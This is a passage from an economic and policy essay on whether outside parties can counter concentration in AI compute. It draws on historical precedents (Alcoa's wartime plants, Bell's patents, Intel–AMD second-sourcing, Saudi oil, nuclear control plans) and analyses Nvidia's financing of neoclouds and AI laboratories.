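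All of this evidence comes from Europe and from powers with European roots. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) looks beyond these powers in eight case studies, which range from the Middle East under Assyria (900–600 BC) to East Asia between 1300 and 1900. The book tests whether states usually balance against a would-be dominant power and whether, as a result, most international systems have two or more leading states of similar strength rather than one.

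*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007) covers more than 2,000 years and finds no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, the state of Qin split the alliances against it and had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC. Assyria dominated its region for more than a century before the Babylonians and the Medes destroyed its capital in 612 BC. In East Asia, China's neighbours mostly accepted its superior position for centuries.

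Eight selected cases cannot give a reliable failure rate, but they do show that modern Europe, where no state conquered all the others, is a poor guide to what usually happens. Nexon (2009), in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that the strong versions of the theory were inconsistent with the evidence. He thought a weaker version might hold if it separated what states try to do from whether a balance results, since states may balance and still lose.

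The most recent case is the United States, which has had no rival of equal strength since 1991. The realist Christopher Layne predicted in the early 1990s that new great powers would soon rise to counter it. He later wrote that "these predictions were wrong", although he thought his reasoning was sound and that China's rise might yet confirm it. Levy and Thompson do not find the lack of balancing puzzling, because they consider the United States mainly a sea power and think the other great powers have never feared that it would invade them.

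### Which conditions carry over to compute

A leading AI developer currently looks more like a sea power than a land power, because most other companies and governments gain more by buying its service than by opposing it. If the historical pattern holds, they will tend to align with the leader as it grows. Crowe's advice would also suit such a developer, which could reduce the pressure to restrain it by selling widely on fair terms and leaving its customers' own businesses alone.

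That could change if the leader kept its best models for itself, or if a government came to believe that AI could help someone overthrow it. The threat would then be more like an army on the border, and Levy and Thompson's European results would be the better guide. Those results suggest that other states would oppose the leader, but only once it was close to dominance.

Opposing a rival late did Britain less harm than it would do a balancer of AI. Nearly eight years passed between Napoleon's victory at Austerlitz and his defeat at Leipzig. Emberson estimates that AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every seven months. If it kept doing so over the same length of time, it would grow more than 10,000-fold. This calculation shows how little time a coalition might have to fail, recover and try again, though it is not a forecast.

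Britain could keep opposing Napoleon because the Channel and its navy protected it. He repeatedly defeated its allies but never landed an army in England. The large cloud companies are partly protected in a similar way by their other businesses, since Amazon or Google would still earn money if the AI developer it backed went bankrupt. A smaller company that has borrowed heavily to buy chips and rent them out may not survive one bad investment. Even the largest companies would be less protected if the leading developer's AI became good enough to compete with their main businesses.

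A growing army was also fairly easy to see. Governments had to call up men, buy horses and move regiments, and foreign officers watched them do it. Germany published its plans to expand its navy in a series of laws from 1898, which gave Crowe and his colleagues years to respond. Britain still misjudged the pace of German shipbuilding. In 1909 the Admiralty feared that Germany might have as many as 17 modern battleships by the spring of 1912, but Germany finished only about half that number. Britain had meanwhile ordered eight of its own in a single year.

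Data centres resemble those battleships. They take a year or more to build, use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. An outsider can therefore estimate the leader's computing capacity, though perhaps no more accurately than the Admiralty estimated the German fleet. But a balancer watching construction sites would not see an improvement in training methods, even one that let the leader get twice as much from the chips it already had.

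## Industrial and nuclear precedents for spreading capacity

In industry, an outsider can sometimes transfer the leader's factories, patents or orders to its rivals, whereas Britain could pay its allies to fight Napoleon but could not give them part of his army. Aluminium is the closest precedent for AI compute because a smelter, like a data centre, is an expensive building whose equipment is useless without a large supply of cheap electricity.

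### Selling the wartime aluminium plants

From 1909 until 1940 Alcoa was the only American producer of primary aluminium, which is smelted from ore rather than recovered from scrap. Counting imports, it held a little over 90% of the market in the mid-1930s. The Justice Department sued in 1937 and lost at trial, but in March 1945 an appeals court held that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market. The court put off deciding whether to break Alcoa up because the government was about to change the industry by other means.

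The armed forces needed far more aluminium than Alcoa could make. Time's *More Aluminum* reported a federal plan to spend $250 million on new plants, which the government would own and three private companies, including Alcoa, would operate. By the end of the war the government had nine smelters, eight of which Alcoa had built and run. Together the nine could produce about 1.3 billion pounds a year, roughly twice as much as Alcoa's own smelters.

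A 1944 law required the government to sell its surplus property in ways that discouraged monopoly. *Second break-up* (Hanners, 2017) describes how officials who had fought Alcoa for a decade saw the surplus plants as a chance to bring competition to the industry. This is one of the few cases in which the third party openly said it aimed to counter concentration.

According to Knox (1950), the federal judge who later reviewed the sales in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, the government first had to get the plants back from Alcoa, which held leases on most of the large ones until 1947 or 1948. A clause let the government cancel if output fell below 40% of capacity for six months. Output dipped just under that level in the summer of 1945, and the government gave notice in August. Alcoa then offered to lease the refinery at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas. To create a competitor, the government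 turned Alcoa down and later accepted worse financial terms from Reynolds Metals, a foil maker that had begun smelting in 1941 with government loans.

Patents were the next obstacle, because Hurricane Creek could refine low-grade local ore only with processes that Alcoa had patented. In January 1946 Stuart Symington, the official in charge of the sales, published a letter accusing Alcoa of using its patents to block the deal with Reynolds. Within days, Alcoa offered a free licence, provided that it got free use of any improvements.

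Reynolds and a newcomer, Kaiser, first leased their main plants, then bought most of them in 1949. They paid 5% of the price at once and the rest over 25 years at 4% interest, and they could pay in aluminium instead of cash. Knox estimated that the plants sold in 1949 were worth about $73 million more than the two companies agreed to pay. That discount equalled more than four-fifths of their combined net worth at the time.

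The table gives each company's share of the three companies' combined primary production. The figures come from Knox and a second judge, Cashin (1957), in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*.

| Year | Alcoa | Reynolds | Kaiser | Total (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100% | none | none | 327 |
| 1947 | 56% | 28% | 16% | 1,143 |
| 1949 | 48% | 30% | 22% | 1,208 |
| 1956 (nine months) | 47% | 26% | 27% | 2,381 |

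Alcoa's share halved while its output grew. In the first nine months of 1956 it made more than three times as much aluminium as in the whole of 1939. The government had strengthened Alcoa's competitors without shrinking Alcoa, which was easier because the market was growing so fast.

Only about two-fifths of the government's smelting capacity went to Reynolds and Kaiser. A smelter needed electricity at about 0.4 cents a kilowatt-hour to compete, and some of the wartime plants had paid 0.65 cents. Plants without cheap power became warehouses, were scrapped, or stood idle in reserve. A public body that gave a follower chips but no affordable electricity would have the same problem.

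The new companies also still depended on Alcoa. Kaiser bought 92% of its ore from Alcoa in the three years to September 1949, and spent about 10% more than Alcoa to make a pound of aluminum. The Justice Department warned that Kaiser might start to want a strong Alcoa, to protect its own supply. Knox thought this was somewhat exaggerated but agreed that the dependence was a handicap. An AI developer that rents its chips from a competitor is in a similar position.

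Knox refused to break up Alcoa, partly because the government had sold plants to Reynolds and Kaiser so cheaply that any company carved out of Alcoa would struggle to match their costs. The same subsidy made it harder for a new company to enter. But Knox did order the large shareholders who owned stock in both Alcoa and its Canadian sister company, Aluminium Limited, to sell their shares in one or the other, hoping that Aluminium Limited would become another serious rival. He also kept the case open for five years.

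When the government asked for five more years, Cashin found little reason to worry about the two companies' future. Kaiser had passed Reynolds, and Knox's prediction that nobody else would enter had proved wrong. Anaconda, a copper company, had opened a smelter in 1955, and two more newcomers planned to follow. But the government had helped here too, by letting companies write off most of the cost of new smelters against tax in five years during and after the Korean War, and by promising to buy metal they could not sell. Two smaller applicants, Apex and Wheland, gave up despite offers of help. Each had a net worth of less than $5 million and needed about $85 million.

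Competition among the three was also weaker than their market shares suggest. On 10 August 1956 Alcoa raised its price for basic aluminium to 25 cents a pound. Kaiser matched it on 11 August, Reynolds on 13 August and Aluminium Limited on 14 August. Demand exceeded supply, so the matching increases do not prove that the companies had an agreement. Buyers faced the same price everywhere but could still choose their supplier, which matters more than a choice of prices if the concern is a single company controlling a vital material.

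### Opening Bell's patents

The government tried a different remedy on the Bell System, which ran most American telephone service, made its own equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric, and did its research at Bell Labs. The Justice Department sued in 1949, accusing Bell of shutting other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market, and originally wanted to separate Western Electric from the rest of Bell. The case was settled in January 1956 by a court order called a consent decree, which left Bell whole. In exchange, Bell had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents free of royalties and stay out of most other businesses. The patents covered inventions far from telephony, including the transistor.

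Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how the 1956 decree affected inventions that built on Bell's patents. A patent usually cites the earlier patents it builds on, so they used citations as a rough count of follow-on inventions. Citations also change for other reasons, since patents attract fewer as they age and electronics was growing anyway. To account for this, they matched Bell's patents exactly with comparable patents from other owners, which the decree did not affect, and attributed to the decree only changes that appeared in Bell's patents and not in the matched ones.

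Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found a lasting increase in citations to Bell's patents, but only outside telecommunications. In their 2017 working paper, they estimated that the patents drew 17% more citations overall than they otherwise would have. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

Citations are an indirect measure, since an invention can lead to many patents and few products. The matching also cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, publicity around the decree may have led some inventors to notice Bell's patents for the first time. Still, publicity alone would not explain why the effect did not extend to the telephone business.

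A more likely reason is that free patents did not bring telephone equipment makers any customers. Bell's local companies were by far the largest buyers, and they kept buying from Western Electric. Makers of hearing aids or computers could find customers without Bell, so a free licence removed a real barrier for them. The decree therefore spread Bell's inventions widely without weakening its hold on the telephone equipment market, which had prompted the lawsuit. That hold lasted until another antitrust case broke up the company in 1984.

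Open-weight AI models resemble Bell's patents in this respect. Anyone may use them, but a company that wants to serve millions of people still needs compute and customers. Among smaller firms, those building products in fields where the leading developers do not compete may gain most.

### Making a supplier license its competitor

Large customers have sometimes spread capacity without a court's help. A manufacturer that designs its product around one company's chip is in trouble if that company has a fire, falls behind on orders or raises its price. From the 1960s, electronics buyers often insisted on a second source, meaning another company able to make the same part, so the supplier had to help a competitor make it or lose the order.

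In the Computer History Museum's oral history *Intel 386 Microprocessor*, former Intel employees recall that customers' demands led the company to transfer its technology to competitors. About a dozen other companies around the world made Intel's 8085 processor, some with Intel's help and others with only a patent licence.

A company with only a patent licence had to take the chip apart and work out how to copy it. One with full help received the design data it needed to make the masks, the stencils used to print circuits onto silicon. According to a legal history filed with AMD's *Form 10-Q*, having this data made it fairly quick and easy to develop a compatible chip.

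IBM's personal computer, launched in 1981, used an Intel processor. According to Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps* (2007), IBM would use Intel's family of chips only if Intel provided a second source. Intel chose AMD, a smaller rival that already had rights to some of Intel's patents under a 1976 agreement. In 1982 the two companies signed a contract to exchange products, so AMD got designs without having to copy them from scratch.

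IBM wanted a secure supply of processors, and a stronger AMD was a side effect. IBM also bought a stake in Intel at about the same time, which suggests it was more worried about Intel's health than about Intel's power.

The arrangement weakened once Intel could sell without it. When Intel launched the 386 processor in 1985, it decided not to share the design with AMD. Compaq, a newer computer maker, released a 386 machine the following year, before IBM did. As other companies' PCs took sales from IBM, IBM's demand for a second source mattered less to Intel.

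AMD took the dispute to arbitration. Intel had been able to slow the exchange because the contract required each side to find the other's products acceptable. AMD offered a display chip, but the two companies never agreed on its specification. Tech Monitor reported that the arbitrator, Barton Phelps, found no evidence that Intel had tried to negotiate one and held Intel in breach on that point. AMD said it would rather have the masks for the 386 than cash. It eventually copied the chip on its own and began selling its version in 1991, more than five years after Intel.

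AMD survived as a much smaller competitor to Intel. In November 2009 Intel agreed to pay AMD $1.25 billion to settle a later round of disputes, and the companies signed a new patent cross-licence (AMD, 2009). AMD now also competes with Nvidia in AI chips. Nobody at IBM could have planned that in 1982, but IBM's unwillingness to rely on a single supplier made it more likely.

In AI, second-sourcing could spread capacity among chip makers but concentrate it among AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most important users of AI chips and have good reason to want alternatives to Nvidia. If they help a second chip maker grow, chip supply becomes less concentrated, but the two laboratories may also get more compute at lower prices. Nvidia has done the reverse by supporting small cloud companies that compete with its largest customers.

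### Saudi Arabia's spare oil

Factories, patents and chip designs can be transferred permanently, whereas Saudi Arabia's influence over the oil market came from capacity that it kept and could turn on or off. In the late 1970s the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, produced nearly half the world's crude oil. Saudi Arabia was the largest producer among them and the only one that could change its output by millions of barrels a day without great difficulty, which made it what the industry calls a swing producer.

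In December 1976 most OPEC members decided to raise their prices by 10%, with another 5% to follow. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted only 5%, and Saudi Arabia raised its production to put pressure on the others. By the following July the two sides had agreed on 10%, and the majority dropped the second increase. Although Saudi Arabia could not set the price alone, it could use its production to make a price it opposed hard to sustain.

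In the 1980s, by contrast, OPEC had to produce less to keep prices up. Oil prices had more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, so consumers used less oil and countries outside OPEC, such as Britain, Norway and Mexico, produced more. OPEC set quotas in 1982, and in March 1983 it gave Saudi Arabia the job of adjusting its own output to market demand. Other members regularly exceeded their quotas.

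Saudi output fell from nearly 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 3.4 million in 1985, and to little more than 2 million that August. Saudi Arabia's cuts over those four years roughly equaled the fall in OPEC's total output. Saudi oil revenue dropped from roughly $119 billion to $26 billion. At $28 a barrel, each million barrels a day that Saudi Arabia cut cost it about $10 billion a year in sales, while the higher price benefited every other exporter, including those outside OPEC that had cut nothing.

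In the autumn of 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped cutting its output to support the oil price. It began selling oil under contracts that guaranteed refiners a profit, and its output roughly doubled within months. The price fell from about $30 a barrel in November to near $10 the next summer. This hurt Saudi Arabia too, but it hurt other OPEC members enough that the group agreed in December 1986 on new quotas, this time including one for Saudi Arabia.

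Saudi Arabia's experience is relevant to a balancer between a leader and a follower, although it was not one itself, because it was defending a price and was the largest exporter in the group for most of this period. Spare capacity gave it influence as long as it could credibly either raise or cut output. After it had cut output for years, everyone expected it to do so again and planned accordingly, as Hume complained that Britain's allies did.

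A cloud company that kept AI chips idle to restrain the leading AI developer would lose most of the chips' value within a few years, whereas the oil Saudi Arabia leaves in the ground keeps much of its value.

### Spreading nuclear plants, and the fuel bank

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a panel of five consultants how the world might control the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's power company in the Tennessee Valley, led the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

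The panel thought that a promise not to build bombs would fail if it were backed only by inspectors. The mines and plants that supply peaceful reactors also supply most of what a bomb needs, so governments would compete to own them and each would suspect the others. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own or control the uranium supply and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries and companies could keep the safer work, such as research with radioactive materials and power reactors using fuel that was hard to turn into a weapon.

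A government could still seize the authority's plants on its own soil. The report proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that no seizure would give one state a decisive lead. If ten countries each hosted a plant of the same size, a government that seized one would control only a tenth of the world's capacity and would have no finished bombs. The seizure would also warn other countries, which could then start building weapons from roughly the same position.

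This design is meant to limit the danger if the authority collapses, much as spreading compute would guard against exclusive access to AI. But the protection depends on the plants being of similar size and on the remaining hosts being willing to act. If one country had held six of the ten plants, its neighbours would have been much less protected.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties that no great power could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons and the destruction of existing ones first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August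 1949.

The Soviet Union had a substantive reason to object to the plan, which would have required it to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. A follower has little reason to accept equal shares later if it must first accept a permanent disadvantage in experience. The same problem would arise if the leading AI developer, or its government, offered to put compute under international control after reaching a level that nobody else had reached.

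Countries eventually built something far smaller, a reserve of reactor fuel. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards the reserve if governments contributed another $100 million. The International Atomic Energy Agency approved the plan in 2010, opened a storage site in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received the fuel in 2019. The reserve holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years or all the world's reactors for roughly three days.

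A country can buy enriched uranium from the bank if its normal supply fails for reasons outside its control and it meets the agency's safeguards rules. The bank is meant to reduce countries' need to build their own enrichment plants, which can also make bomb material. It spreads access to enriched uranium while trying to keep the number of plants small, whereas the 1946 plan would have spread the plants themselves. It gives a country with one or two reactors some insurance against being cut off, but it cannot affect the balance between countries that already enrich uranium.

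A government could provide public compute by giving researchers time on a shared computer, as some public programmes now do, or by helping to set up independent data centres that could still run if the leader withdrew its services. Only the independent data centres would leave others with capacity of their own in a crisis.

### What gave the outsiders leverage

The American government could change the aluminium industry quickly because it owned idle plants, and Reynolds and Kaiser were running some of them within a year of the war's end. Intel badly wanted IBM's business for a few years, which gave IBM leverage even though it did not own Intel's factories. Both third parties could offer or withhold something without first persuading the rest of the world to cooperate. Lilienthal's panel lacked this leverage because its plan required the two most powerful states to agree on who would disarm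 first.

The leaders also had their own reasons to accept these interventions. Alcoa released its patents while a court was considering whether to break it up. Bell gave up royalties and was able to keep Western Electric. Intel shared its designs as long as this helped it sell more chips. Each stopped cooperating, or probably would have, when it saw nothing more to gain or fear.

The comparison suggests that the large cloud companies are better placed than governments to spread AI capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own much of the existing capacity, as the US government did in aluminium in 1945, while public bodies own little. But the government had no aluminium business of its own to protect, so it could sell its plants cheaply to a rival of Alcoa. A cloud company that sold its data centres cheaply would have to explain the discount to its shareholders, and might be helping a competitor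 to its own AI products.

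## A chip supplier that finances rivals to its largest customers

The smaller companies that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, supports are also its customers, so it can justify that support to its shareholders more easily than a cloud company can. Nvidia also has reason to worry about its largest customers, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium, and may buy less from Nvidia as those chips improve. Nvidia has helped build up neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips and compete with hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon.

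Nvidia openly helps rivals of its largest customers by buying shares in them, guaranteeing their debts, and promising them a minimum income in return for part of their revenue. It could also help by favouring smaller customers when chips are scarce, but Nvidia and outside observers disagree about whether it does.

### Who gets scarce chips

The Information reported that Nvidia supplied two small cloud providers with its latest chips while Microsoft, Google and Amazon had limited access to them. The report described this as a response to the large companies' plans to make their own chips.

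In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Dylan Patel says that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive at the time, wanted "a multipolar world". He thinks Nvidia would be in trouble if only hyperscalers built data centres, or if only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had AI models. Nvidia gets the same price for a chip today whether Google or a neocloud such as CoreWeave buys it. But if CoreWeave is still competing in five years, Google's and Amazon's own chips will be in a weaker position. Sending scarce chips to neoclouds would therefore protect Nvidia later at little cost now.

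Huang rejected this account of how Nvidia allocates chips when Dwarkesh Patel put it to him in *Jensen Huang* in April 2026. He said customers give Nvidia forecasts and place orders, which Nvidia fills "first in, first out", though it may serve someone else first if a buyer's data centre isn't ready. He also said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because he wants customers to be able to rely on the quoted price.

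Nobody outside Nvidia can see its full order book, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Nvidia may have favoured the two small companies when supplying the chips that The Information reported on, or those companies may have ordered earlier or finished their data centres sooner. Dylan Patel infers Huang's motive from Nvidia's commercial position and cites no statement or document.

Even a strict queue helps smaller buyers, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from each chip and would often outbid them in an auction. But buyers need money and a data centre to join the queue. In the same interview, Huang acknowledged that without Nvidia's support, CoreWeave would not exist and two other neoclouds, Nscale and Nebius, would not be where they are. Nvidia could therefore fill every order in turn and still influence who can place one.

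### Shares and guarantees

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that he had made a mistake with Anthropic by assuming that AI laboratories could raise money from venture capitalists, as other start-ups do. Google and Amazon instead invested billions in Anthropic, which used their chips in return. Huang attributed all the growth in TPUs and Trainium to Anthropic and said he would not repeat the mistake. Nvidia has since reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic.

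This is stronger evidence of motive than Dylan Patel's account because it comes from Huang. It shows that he wanted laboratories to use Nvidia's chips, but not that he wanted to hold back the leading laboratories, since two of them received these investments. Huang said that Nvidia tries to invest in every major laboratory and avoids picking winners, whereas a company trying to balance the field would give more to the laboratories that were behind.

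The largest guarantee also benefits a leader, OpenAI. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to support nine buildings on an Ohio campus being built by SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI will lease the buildings for 20 years, and with some exceptions they will contain only Nvidia equipment. The guarantee covers the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*).

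Nvidia's exposure for each building begins only when that building is ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready in its 2029 financial year. Perera's *Who Pays First* (2026) says that Nvidia would then make the main payment only after a serious default by the tenant, time for the tenant to fix it, and a check of the claim by Nvidia. The exposure peaks at $105 billion and falls as OpenAI pays. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by November.

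The table compares the main kinds of support. The figures for the investments and the August lease guarantees come from Fortune (2026), and the other two come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

| Support from Nvidia | Size | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in frontier laboratories | nearly $50 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
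| Guarantees for the Ohio campus | up to $105 billion | OpenAI |
| Revenue-sharing agreements | $32 billion | Neoclouds |
| Guarantees of data-centre leases (August) | $3.5 billion | Neoclouds |

The rows measure different things, since an investment is money spent and a guarantee may never cost anything. Still, most of this support goes to the leading laboratories. Tunguz (2026) puts Nvidia's stakes in all the AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips at $101 billion, so the table probably omits much of the support for smaller firms.

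Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia's money can come back as chip orders. Nvidia responds in *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class* that outside investors will judge each project for themselves. Nvidia has announced partnerships with six financial firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion for data centres, and it may guarantee part of the equipment's later value, for up to 25% of a project. That money could help a small laboratory, but frontier laboratories are eligible too.

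### A revenue-sharing deal, step by step

On 1 July 2026 Nvidia announced an arrangement meant for companies that have customers but cannot borrow. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) explains that neoclouds have trouble borrowing because lenders usually want a five-year contract with a hyperscaler, or a guarantee from one, before they will finance a neocloud's chips. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on a loan backed by Meta but about 10% on unsecured bonds. A neocloud that wants cheap credit therefore has to rent its chips to the companies it is supposed to compete with, or to a laboratory with a hyperscaler behind it.

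Under Nvidia's arrangement, Nvidia makes the promise instead of a hyperscaler. Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, was one of the first to sign. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* says the agreement runs for six years and covers up to 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Nvidia's promise is worth $4.88 billion. Over six years, 40,000 chips provide about 2.1 billion chip-hours, so the guaranteed price averages roughly $2.30 an hour.

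The companies have not disclosed how they split the revenue. Nishball and colleagues use made-up but realistic prices to show how one chip might earn its money in the first year:

1. A start-up rents the chip from the neocloud for $6.75 an hour.
2. Nvidia has guaranteed $3.68 an hour, and the neocloud keeps all of that.
3. The other $3.07 is shared. If Nvidia's share is 40%, it receives $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $1.84.
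4. The neocloud ends up with $5.52 an hour. Nvidia gets $1.23 an hour on top of the price it charged for the chip.

If demand collapses and no customer will pay $3.68, Nvidia has to rent the chip itself at that price. The neocloud would then make little or no profit, but it could still repay its loan. Lenders base the loan amount on this bad case, so they don't also need a hyperscaler's promise.

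In this example, Nvidia's share averages about 18% of revenue over six years and cuts the neocloud's estimated annual return from 40.7% to 25.4%. That is expensive insurance for a company that could have borrowed without it, but a company that could not have borrowed had no way to earn the 40.7%. Nishball and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which advises lenders on these loans, so they have a commercial interest in the market's growth.

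SemiAnalysis describes the programme's purpose as opening the market to buyers other than hyperscalers and large laboratories, and mentions that hyperscalers' own chips compete with Nvidia's. This resembles Dylan Patel's reading but is not independent support for it, because he founded SemiAnalysis. In its announcement, Nvidia also says that it wants to give start-ups and research organisations access to compute and that the deals will bring it recurring income, but it does not mention rival chips. AMD has no dominant position to defend and has offered similar guarantees since 2025, which suggests that the guarantees are at least partly an ordinary way to sell chips.

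### Why a supplier gains from a close race

Dylan Patel's explanation depends on the threat from rival chips. A supplier could want close competition among its customers even if nobody else made chips, because closely matched buyers spend more trying to beat each other.

Economists study this with a lottery contest, often called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose two AI developers compete for a prize, such as leadership of the market, which is worth v₁ to one and v₂ to the other. They spend x₁ and x₂ on compute, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total, as if every dollar bought a lottery ticket. The first developer's expected profit is

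v₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

It keeps spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. The second developer does the same, which gives two conditions:

v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and v₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

Together they mean that the developers spend in proportion to their prizes, and that total spending is

x₁ + x₂ = v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂).

| Prize to the leader | Prize to the follower | Total spending |
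|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 90 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |

The prizes total 100 in both the first and last rows, but the supplier sells almost three times as much when the two prizes are equal. When they are unequal, the follower has too little to gain to spend much, so the leader can win without spending much either. Raising the leader's prize by 10 hardly changes the supplier's sales, while raising the follower's by 10 increases them by 7.4. At a gross margin of about 75%, like Nvidia's, those extra sales would bring in about 5.5 of gross profit, which is the most the supplier should pay to raise the follower's prize by 10.

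A supplier also sells more when more developers compete. If *n* equal developers compete for a prize worth V to each, they spend V(n − 1)/n in total. For a prize of 50, that is 25 with two developers, about 33 with three, 40 with five and 45 with ten. The third developer adds more than 8 to the supplier's sales, and the tenth adds less than 1. A supplier would therefore want several strong rivals but gain little from adding many more.

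Unlike the developers, the supplier has no interest in restraint. If two equal developers agreed to halve their spending, each would save money and have the same chance of winning, but the supplier would lose half its sales. A supplier with these incentives would want the developers to be evenly matched and to keep spending, whatever effect a closer race has on safety.

The model leaves out the current shortage. Nvidia says demand exceeds supply, so it can already sell every chip it makes, and a closer race would not increase this year's sales. A closer race would matter more once supply caught up, or if Nvidia raised its prices, as it plans to next financial year. The model also assumes that all the money goes to one supplier. Nvidia would gain little from even a perfectly matched race between Google and Anthropic if both used TPUs.

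### Who ends up using the chips

Nvidia's sales have become less dependent on hyperscalers. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its data-centre revenue included $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The second group's share was 44%. Nvidia's reported growth rates imply that this share was 31% a year earlier and 45% in the previous quarter, so the shift paused.

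These figures show who bought the chips, not who uses them. A neocloud can buy 10,000 chips and rent them all to OpenAI. Nvidia's *NVIDIA AI Cloud Ecosystem Expands Worldwide* says that CoreWeave, Nscale, Firmus and IREN are expanding partly to support the development of frontier models, and that Nvidia's cloud partners are meeting demand from leading AI laboratories. Firmus, which is building a campus in Indonesia for up to 170,000 chips, was one of the first neoclouds to sign a revenue-sharing deal.

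Chips can also reach the leading AI companies after Nvidia sells them to someone else, because the buyer can rent them to the highest bidder even if Nvidia refuses to auction them. Nvidia helped finance Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. According to Dylan Patel, Google now pays xAI $11 an hour for each chip it rents, and Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX at above the market rate.

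The revenue-sharing deals could do more for smaller developers. Neoclouds may rent to anyone for any period, though Nishball and colleagues say that a six-year lease to one customer would go against the spirit of the programme. A one-year lease of a GB300 chip currently costs $6.75 an hour and a six-year lease about $4.00, so neoclouds have a good reason to serve start-ups that want short contracts. If the shortage ended and short-term prices fell, a long lease to a leading laboratory would look safer.

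Dylan Patel singles out Thinking Machines among the new laboratories. He says its annual revenue is a few hundred million dollars, a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute in one quarter. Nvidia's support has clearly produced more companies that rent out compute, which makes it harder for any one hyperscaler to cut off a laboratory. There is much less evidence that it has produced another laboratory able to catch the leaders.

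Even the ownership of compute may have changed less than Nvidia's sales suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose in 2024 and 2025, even though Nvidia was already helping neoclouds. Those estimates include chips the hyperscalers design themselves, which Nvidia cannot allocate, and do not cover the growth in Nvidia's sales to other customers during 2026.

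### Nvidia's own dominance

Nvidia is itself one of the most concentrated parts of the AI industry. Its *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Third Quarter Fiscal 2027* reports $65.3 billion in profit on $115.8 billion of revenue in the latest quarter. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to buying components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. When Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang whether this left rival chip makers unable to get enough memory, he replied that Nvidia could make commitments that others would find hard to match.

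The neoclouds gain some independence from the hyperscalers by depending more on Nvidia. Kaiser relied on Alcoa for ore, but it got its smelters and credit from the government. Sharon AI gets both its chips and its credit support from Nvidia, which also takes part of its revenue. If Sharon AI switched to AMD's chips, it might also need another guarantor.

This support is also vulnerable to a downturn. If rental prices fell below the guaranteed levels, many neoclouds would ask Nvidia to rent their chips at the same time, probably just as its chip sales were falling. Nvidia would have to pay out heavily and would then control a large amount of compute. It could use some of that compute itself, because it also develops AI models. Its commitments to rent cloud services and data centres, mainly for its own research and development, rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in one quarter.

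Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download most open-weight models. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reports that Nvidia's stated aim is to make AI more open and accessible. That aim suits Nvidia commercially, because people who download models need chips to run them, and many will not design their own. But the site also serves people who use AMD's or Google's chips, and as its owner, Nvidia could make models for its own chips easier to find or quicker to run. There is no evidence that it plans to do so. Still, after the purchase, laboratories that publish open weights as an alternative to the leading AI developers would depend on the leading chip supplier to distribute them.

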